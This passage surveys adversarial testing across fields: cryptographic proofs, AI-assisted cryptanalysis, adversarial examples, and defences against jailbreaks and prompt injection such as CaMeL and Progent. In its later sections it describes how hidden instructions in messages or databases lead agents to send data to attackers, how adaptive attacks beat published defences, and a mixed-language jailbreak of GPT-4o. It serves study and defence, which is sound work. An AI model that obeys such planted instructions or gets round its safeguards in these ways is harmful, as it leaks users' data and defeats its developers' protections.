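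In this case, theorists had a suitable definition before the attack. In 1990 and 1991 they published stronger games, in which the attacker can also ask the referee to decrypt messages of her choice. If a scheme survives such a game, its error messages reveal nothing useful, because the attacker could have learned at least as much from the decryptions. Most engineers ignored the stronger games until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed why they mattered by using error messages and about a million queries to decrypt an RSA-protected session.

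### Analysing TLS before its release

The standards group that wrote TLS 1.3 tried to break with this history. Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe described earlier versions as products of a "design-release-break-patch" cycle. For the new version, the group published its drafts, asked researchers to analyse them and delayed the release to give the researchers time.

Some researchers proved reductions for the core of the protocol, and others used automatic tools descended from Lowe's approach. Cas Cremers and colleagues analysed a draft together with a proposed feature that let a server ask a user to identify himself partway through a connection. They found that a malicious server could pass the user's reply to another server and impersonate him there, much as Mallory had impersonated Alice. The group changed the design before releasing the standard in August 2018. It also removed CBC and the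 form of RSA encryption that Bleichenbacher had attacked.

A few months later, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on TLS 1.3. It works when two computers share a secret key in advance and each acts sometimes as client and sometimes as server. An attacker can send a computer's own messages back to it, so that it connects to itself. The published proofs did not cover a computer that played both roles with one key. This problem is much narrower than the padding attacks and affects few ordinary web users. TLS 1.3 is good evidence that analysis before release can remove serious flaws, although engineers had also learned from two decades of attacks what to leave out.

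### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes thought that cryptographers were overselling their proofs. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they circulated in 2004, they objected that the phrase sounds like a guarantee when the results depend on an assumption and a definition. They also pointed to errors, including one in the proof for OAEP, a padding method for RSA that Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published in 1994 and that industry standards had adopted. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish the level of security people had relied on. Other researchers soon found a valid proof for OAEP with RSA, but it gave a weaker guarantee.

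Koblitz and Menezes were also worried about how much a reduction loses. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve, and a reduction turns any attack on the scheme into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack. The proof then excludes only attacks of fewer than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The scheme may still be strong, but the proof is almost no evidence of that. People often ignored this loss and chose key sizes as if breaking the scheme were as hard as solving the problem.

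Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism rested on misconceptions, and defended exact definitions and rigorous analysis as essential to the field. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007. He agreed that people often misunderstood what a proof implied for a real system, and wanted theorists and practitioners to be more careful about it.

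The padding attacks support Koblitz and Menezes, because engineers trusted schemes on the strength of proofs that omitted something important. But OAEP also helps their opponents. Shoup could find the gap because Bellare and Rogaway had written down an exact claim and an argument for it. Without a proof to check, he would have had to wait for somebody to find an attack. None of these errors is a reason to prefer a scheme with no proof, and Koblitz and Menezes did not recommend one. They wanted people to rely less on proofs and give them a more modest name.

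### Could security be a science?

In 2010 the Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether there could be a science of computer security. JASON answered that the field has no laws of nature to discover, because people build the systems and attackers change their behaviour. It saw more promise in an applied science that borrowed from logic, cryptography and model checking.

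In 2017, Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot complained that researchers kept confusing mathematical results about a model with observations about the world.

They also stressed an asymmetry that Herley had described the year before: a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. This makes advice about what security requires hard to disprove. If an expert claims that a password must contain a punctuation mark to be secure, refuting the claim would require a secure password without one, and years without a break-in would not prove that the password was secure. Organisations therefore keep adding such rules and seldom find grounds to remove any.

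Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym objected that year to the complaint that security is not yet a science. They thought it relied on an outdated picture of science, modelled on physics, that biology wouldn't fit either. Their objection addresses JASON's point about laws better than it addresses Herley's asymmetry. Cryptographers reduce the difficulty by making claims that an attack could clearly refute, such as that nobody can recover a 128-bit AES key much faster than by trying every key. They still can't confirm such a claim, only observe that no attack has refuted it so far.

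### AI and the value of survival

A scheme that survives attack deserves more confidence if the attackers were likely to find any weakness it had. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new scheme has a serious weakness, and reviewers find none. If they would find such a weakness nine times out of ten, the chance that it exists drops to about 9%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance drops only to about 47%.

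AI has started to show how good past reviews of cryptographic schemes were. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that cryptanalysis suits AI unusually well because the goals are exact and a computer can check success immediately. The paper predicts that AI agents will end "security by scarcity of human attention", in which a scheme stays safe because few experts have had time to attack it.

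HAWK seems to have been such a scheme. It is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find one efficiently, but nobody had done so. The number of steps needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but users would have had to double the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed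 the finding and withdrew the scheme from the competition.

Green found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Human experts can also overlook something for years. In 2022, an attack that took about an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competitions.

The same model made much less progress against AES, which had already withstood far more scrutiny than HAWK. It sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but did not break the full cipher, which has ten rounds. To use the attack, someone would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking that the result was correct, whereas anyone could check the attack on HAWK by running it.

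Older public-key systems have weakened more gradually. The security of RSA depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, and 1,024-bit numbers were once the standard size. In September 2026 one group of researchers forged a signature for a 1,024-bit RSA key without factoring it. Two AI agents at Google DeepMind then repeated the attack with cryptographers' help. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents cut the work from 1,380 years on one processor core to 391, mostly through better code and organisation. Factoring the same number would take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

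The attack works only if the attacker can first get the signing device to answer about four billion queries containing data she has chosen. It does not apply to the many devices that compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of each message themselves before signing. Like the padding attacks, it depends on how the system handles requests from strangers. The agents worked with a signing device simulated in software and a test problem known in advance.

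DeepMind's second result is a method for factoring many keys at once. After a shared preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key, each 1,024-bit key would take about a thirtieth as much. Breaking 100 keys would take about 4.3 times the work of breaking one. This saving is a mathematical estimate, and nobody has yet implemented the method.

Neither result was a great shock, since NIST had long since stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* adds that the September attack lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses. When attacks improve gradually like this, users have time to move to longer keys. A scheme's record of surviving attacks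 is a much poorer guide to the risk of a sudden discovery, like that of the symmetry in HAWK.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes US agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". But both companies plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

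The joint statement defends such research by arguing that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The weakened cryptography had earned trust this way. Its users had good evidence that human experts would not break it soon, and they treated this as evidence about the mathematics. As with software flaws, attackers with similar models may find the same weaknesses, so early testing is now more valuable, although past results are less reassuring than they were.

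The companies and the agencies want everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The main ones come with reductions to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But cryptographers judge those problems to be hard because attacks on them have failed. The official analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, noted that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, 2026).

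In the same week as the joint statement, Anthropic published quantum algorithms that do use this structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that they work only on lattices far larger than those in the standards and break nothing in use. Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose secrets through a mistake in a hurried change. Otto reports that Anthropic is nonetheless "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. In its advice, the NSA gives as much weight to being able to replace an algorithm quickly as to the strength of any one algorithm.

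## What happened when machine learning defences were attacked?

Attackers broke most of the defences. Researchers have published thousands of papers on how to stop people from fooling machine learning systems, but many defences that looked nearly perfect when their creators tested them failed once somebody designed an attack for them. The defences with the best record either prove a narrow property of a model or surround it with ordinary code that limits what it can do. Both approaches usually make the system less useful.

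### A cat that becomes guacamole

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny change to a picture could make an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) give a wrong answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph that a classifier labels as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, the classifier labels it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

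Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues soon offered a partial explanation. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing one number by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.001, but changing all 3,072 by that much, each in the direction that raises the total, raises it by about 3. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave enough like this sum that many invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

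Nobody could verify a classifier the way Klein's team had verified seL4, because nobody can write an exact specification of what makes a picture a cat. Researchers adopted a much narrower rule, that changing a picture by less than a fixed amount must not change its label. The rule defined failure, but they had no accepted theory of how to build a network that obeyed it.

Researchers had an unusually good way to test defences. Training adjusts a network so that it makes fewer errors, and much the same calculation can adjust a picture so that the network makes more. A computer can therefore search for failures automatically. Carlini told an audience that he could find out in two days whether a defence for images worked. Researchers made progress by proposing defences and attacking them.

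### Thirty-two defences for images

In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. The other two relied on training the network on adversarial examples, and even with the better one, the network classified only about 47% of attacked pictures correctly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they examined.

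Altogether, the attacks defeated 29 of the 32 defences completely and one partly. The researchers chose what to attack, so the proportion may be different among all published defences. But most of these papers had passed expert review, and the 2018 study covered every defence at the conference that was claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

The 2020 result was especially discouraging because researchers already knew that they had to test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and tailors the attack to it. The researchers who proposed the 13 defences had tried to do this, but had not attacked their own work well enough.

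Carlini's talk describes a later defence from a top security conference. It classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, but when he ran the paper's own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%. The attack was plainly not working, since it should have lowered accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini told researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, that his own field was a cautionary tale. It had produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem that a five-year-old can solve. In 2020 the best results on a standard set of small images seemed to be rising steadily toward about 90% accuracy under attack, but then levelled off.

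Carlini thought alignment researchers had a harder problem. A computer can check whether a label is wrong, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a chatbot gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker cannot adjust it in tiny steps, as they can with the brightness of a pixel. These difficulties hinder both attackers and anyone who wants to check a defence. When Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend because it offers fewer possible inputs, Carlini agreed that it might, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

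He advised the audience to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because "you're going to lose". This advice was about choosing goals, and he did not tell them to stop testing. He also conceded that his field may have made its problem too hard by letting the attacker see the whole network and alter any pixel. A company can keep its model private, limit the number of attempts and close suspicious accounts.

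Carlini argued that even people who mainly fear accidents should care about attackers, because if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, it won't misbehave by chance either. This is true for the best possible attacker, but real attackers may miss a failure that ordinary use later triggers, just as decades of testing missed flaws in OpenSSL.

### The same mistake with language models

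Attackers try to misuse language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages, move money or delete files.

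In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team used automated searches and ran a contest with more than 500 people.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
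| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

The team followed each paper's own test procedure where it could, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. A 95% success rate also doesn't mean that 95% of malicious messages get through, because the attackers could keep revising a message until it worked. But a determined attacker can do the same, and fixed tests had not shown how often this would succeed. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. Adaptive attacks on the same kind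 of tasks succeeded 96% of the time.

Repeated attempts can defeat even models that resist most attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In a test with coding agents, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63.0% suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others, and so that the model had some real resistance.

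Later tests found the same weakness in defences that rely on a model's judgement. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on one model but let through 28% of adaptive ones from an attacker with a small budget. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This task was easier than most because the defenders knew exactly which secrets to look for, and nobody could write such a filter for every dangerous piece of advice.

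### How to test against an attacker who adapts

Researchers learned how to test defences meaningfully, though many forgot the lessons when they turned from images to language. Like cryptographers, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. A defence is not secure if somebody can beat it with a day's work on rented computers, even if it withstood an attack by its designers that used less computing power.

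They also recommend using people as well as programs. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time. Against image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had done much better than people. Someone also has to check the scoring, because developers often use another model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and attackers can fool that model too.

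As with reviews of new ciphers, surviving such a test means more if the attackers were likely to find any weakness. The image researchers also got lasting, if partial, protection from one approach, which was to generate fresh attacks throughout training and teach the network to resist them. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks worked much less well, for both images and language.

### A proof that works within a small radius

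Other researchers tried to escape the cycle by proving that no attack of a certain size could succeed. They call this certified robustness. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues published the standard analysis of randomised smoothing, a way to get such a proof for almost any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
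2. Run the classifier on all the copies and return the most common label.
3. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.

If p is more than half, no change smaller than a radius r can alter the answer, where

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. At p = 0.9 the radius shrinks to 0.64.

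The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on the original. The attacker moves the centre and succeeds when less than half of the cloud gets the correct label. A standard result in statistics shows that the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between correct and incorrect labels, perpendicular to the attacker's path. If a share p of the cloud is on the correct side of that boundary, the centre is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from it. The attacker therefore has to move the centre at least that far before half of the cloud is on the wrong side.

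Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a more general formula that also uses the probability q of the second most common label:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

In the worst case the second label gets all the remaining probability, so q = 1 − p and the two formulas agree.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the guarantee is only very probable. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number of noisy copies per input as tens or hundreds of thousands. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% sure only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91 at σ = 0.5. More noise would increase the radius but also blur the picture and cause more mistakes.

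Within the radius, the proof holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented. None of the 12 defences for language models came with a comparable guarantee. But the radius is tiny. It is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers from 0 to 1, a distance of √3 or about 1.73, which is outside a radius of 1.16. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over a standard picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each number moves by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness that a computer normally stores.

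A real attacker has no reason to stay within such limits, and can put a sticker on a road sign to make a car misread it. Cullen and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting a picture may also fall outside the guarantee, and that a certificate based on one measure of distance can miss changes that are small under another. Smoothing was also designed for classifiers, which choose from a list of labels, so it does not directly cover an agent that writes messages and uses tools.

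Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate does not show that the label is correct. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model labels it "guacamole", the altered picture may get its own certificate for that label. The certificate would rule out tampering only if the defender knew that the attacker could not have changed the picture by more than the certified radius, and a defender seldom knows that. They acknowledge that partial protection is better than none, but worry that customers will hear "certified" and neglect other precautions.

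Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a proof that no change within the radius can alter the label. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build the network so that its output can never change faster than its input. Unlike smoothing, this gives a definite guarantee and needs no noisy copies. Their comparison includes BRONet, one of the best networks of this kind from 2025. CIFAR-10 has small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger pictures of a thousand kinds.

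| Pictures | Radius | BRONet (2025), certified | LipNeXt (2026), certified | LipNeXt, accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Smoothing does better on large pictures. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could certify about 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version that computes certificates almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing and certifies more pictures. Even if every picture were certified, the guarantee would not cover stickers or rotations.

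### CaMeL

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere took a different approach to prompt injection. They assumed that an attacker could fool the model and tried to limit the damage. Their system, CaMeL, checks an agent's actions in ordinary code, much as the Anderson panel's reference monitor checks a program's accesses. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the team's messages and send him a confidential report:

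1. A "privileged" model reads the request, but not the messages, and writes a short program: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send the report there.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an address. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It attaches a tag, called a capability, to every piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may read it.
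4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules and allows or refuses the action.

If one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to delete the team's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that does so. An attacker could still plant a false address for Bob, and the program would then run as written and send the report to the attacker. The tags are meant to stop this by letting a rule forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted message.

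The tags resemble the labels in the Bell–LaPadula model, and CaMeL treats the quarantined model much as Bell and LaPadula treated a program that might contain a Trojan horse. CaMeL does not need a theory of how language models work or a way to recognise malicious text. However, it protects only actions, so a hidden message may still make the agent give the user a false summary. The rules also cannot help if someone tricks the user into pasting malicious instructions into the request.

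*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 freely available models, most of them small. About 0.1% of attacks succeeded (20 of 13,935), compared with 17% when the models had no defence.

The cost in usefulness varies widely. By the developers' own figures, which Narisetty and colleagues quote, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% without it. It also processed about 2.8 times as much text. Other researchers measured larger losses:

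- **Five models on a set of professional tasks.** Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. They had not switched on any rules about data.
- **The 15 mostly small models.** Xu and colleagues found that success on ordinary tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. They were promoting a rival defence, but CaMeL's usefulness suffered for a simple reason: weak models often wrote programs that would not run.
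- **Banking tasks with the data rules on.** Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48, about half its rate with the rules off.

Better models should fail fewer tasks because of bad programs, but they cannot prevent the failures caused by the rules. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the user wants an untrusted file to decide where money goes, and a strict rule has to forbid it. Designers of secure operating systems had the same problem with the print spooler and also had to allow exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can make such exceptions explicitly. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its data rules turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's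 contents.

CaMeL's developers had not proved that its tags always follow the data, and Garby and colleagues found that they don't. CaMeL tags only what a program does, so a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Researchers had described this kind of leak in the 1970s. CaMeL also tries again after the rules block a program, so an attacker might learn one more bit of a secret from each refusal. Garby and colleagues used Lean to prove that their own system has a form of noninterference, which rules out the leak through skipped steps. The proof covers the code around the model but not whether the model's answers are correct.

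The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent had to read a database, a second had to write a summary and a third had to send it to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but an attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The third agent treated the summary, including that instruction, as a trusted request and emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. On their version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

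Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested systems like CaMeL mostly on fixed attacks, which made earlier defences seem more secure than they were. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, a related system that checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, compared with 25.8% without Progent. They used one small model and one kind of adaptive attack, so the result is only modest evidence that such systems resist adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences of this type still protected against adaptive attacks.

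Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it matters who writes the rules. Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, which uses the agent's own model to write its list of permissions, and on three with CaMeL, where people write the rules. Developers can also check a plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues added a model checker, the kind of tool that Lowe used on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, to reject plans that could break a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval".

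### Is AI red teaming "security theater"?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early red-teaming exercises on AI systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat. It found no agreement on what a red team should test, who should be on it or what would count as success. Some teams investigated a specific danger, such as risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.

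Because the goal was vague, paid members of the public with limited time kept returning to subjects where they could easily get a bad answer, and may have left harder ones untested. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They proposed questions for organisers to answer, including which version of the model they are testing, what level of risk they will accept, how much time and computing power the testers have, and who will check that the fixes work.

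In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the people and software around it. They want red teams to question a project from its conception to its retirement, starting with whether it needs AI at all. The failure of CaMeL in teams of agents supports their complaint, since tests of each agent alone would have missed it. But their proposal makes it even harder to define success in advance, particularly when a team is questioning whether a project needs AI.

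Defenders of red teaming can reply that it finds real faults. One of the six exercises produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks that other developers could use. Contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone, a defence that had looked almost perfect in fixed tests. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming is valuable and acknowledge that companies may do careful work they don't publish.

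The criticism therefore matters most when a red team finds little. Others can repeat a successful attack even if the team had no threat model, but a failed attack means little unless readers know who the attackers were, what they tried and how long they had, as with the tiger teams of the 1970s. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, found that none of 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. They declined to call the model robust because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and because attacks had succeeded against every leading model in a large adaptive test.

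## Does adversarial AI safety work need a theory first?

Testers need a definition of failure before they can usefully attack an AI system, but they don't need a theory of how to give it good motives. With a definition alone, testers can find failures for developers to fix, but they can't show that no serious failure remains. People who want theory first worry about failures so damaging that developers would get no chance to fix them.

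### Imagined attacks and hidden assumptions

The case for theory first has four premises:

1. A system is safe only if it behaves properly in every situation that an attacker, or a powerful search of any kind, can bring about.
2. Tests cover few of these situations, and a clever search will find ones that the testers missed.
3. Repairing one failure usually leaves its underlying cause in place.
4. With sufficiently advanced AI, a single missed failure could be a catastrophe.

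If all four are true, developers need a sound argument that a design is safe before they build it, and a long record of repaired failures is not enough.

The best-known version of this argument is in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. Yudkowsky imagines a program that takes 1,000 bytes of input, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁸ of being one of them. Random testing would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might work one out in an afternoon.

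Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia." He thinks good security designers also have the deeper skill of making a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. His main example is a file of passwords that an attacker might steal. An ordinary paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may get it to do so. Adding more hidden keys helps little, because a flaw that exposes two of them will probably expose the rest.

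A better designer stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The design then doesn't rely on the file staying secret. The *Security Mindset* entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this debate, adds that each remaining assumption should be very certain. If a design depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. With three such assumptions, it is 86%.

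Yudkowsky suggests writing the assumptions down as plain facts. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes the claims that every password is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The second claim might follow from three others: the site refuses guesses less than a second apart on any connection, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. Together these limit the attacker to about 780 billion guesses, and so to at most about one chance in 1,400 of success.

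The same exercise shows a problem with Yudkowsky's example. Multics had stored its passwords in scrambled form, and the Air Force team unscrambled them. In his example, someone who steals the hashes can test guesses on another computer, where the one-second delay doesn't apply. At a billion guesses a second, they would get through every possible 50-toss password in 13 days. Hashing means the system no longer has to assume that the file is secret, but its security then depends more on the passwords and the hash. Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defence.

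His advice for AI is similar. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very quickly, he replied that developers should not have to guess the speed. The system should stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval, however little time the improvement took. This design principle is much like Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults and does not require a mathematical theory of AI.

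MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a fictional company that plans to think about security only after its trading drones work. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can add security to a finished system, and that small improvements do little for a project that starts badly. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, making success five times as likely still leaves them at 200,000 to 1. But multiplying the odds of success by five raises a 15% chance to 47%. His pessimism about small improvements therefore depends on how bad the starting odds are, and he made up the drone company's odds. His model of good practice is the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers still had to fix many flaws that people found after release.

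### The right fix after years of wrong ones

In *Security Mindset* (2022), a professional security tester who writes as elspood describes an organisation that had the same flaw every year. The flaw allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker puts code into a web page that other people will open. For example, if a shop's website copies customers' comments into a page unchanged, an attacker can submit a comment containing code, and every later visitor's browser will run that code as if the shop had written it.

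The organisation's developers wrote a filter to reject the text that elspood had used in the attack. The next year elspood got past the filter with different text, and the developers made it more complicated. They needed output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as "<", with codes that tell the browser to display them as ordinary text. The right codes depend on where in the page the text will appear. The developers would then not need to recognise malicious comments, because the browser would treat every comment as text.

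elspood concludes that lists of known attacks look only backwards and that developers should fix the underlying cause. But the software industry had to see a great many failed filters before people understood what the right fix was. elspood therefore recommends making the lists anyway, because nobody knows which example will lead to the breakthrough.

This history supports using testing to arrive at a theory. elspood still wants theory first for AI, because researchers probably won't see many real failures of each kind and the first serious one may kill everyone. The prediction of few failures was too pessimistic for prompt injection. Researchers saw many filters fail and then developed systems such as CaMeL, which limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. But nobody can safely collect real examples of an AI system taking control away from people.

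Even in web security, elspood found solutions that make a flaw impossible to introduce for only about 80% of vulnerabilities. These solutions often took something away from programmers, such as direct control of memory. elspood also overstates the case in calling formal proofs of security "provably impossible" because of Turing's halting problem. Turing's result does not stop people from proving that a particular program is secure.

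### Safety added at the end

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, make a similar criticism of how companies train chatbots. A company first trains a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tunes it, partly on examples of requests to refuse. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to adding security to a finished system. GPT-4o, for example, refused to explain how to break into a car when they asked in English or in Japanese, but gave some advice when they asked in Japanese for an answer in English. They suspect that the training examples covered each language but not the combination.

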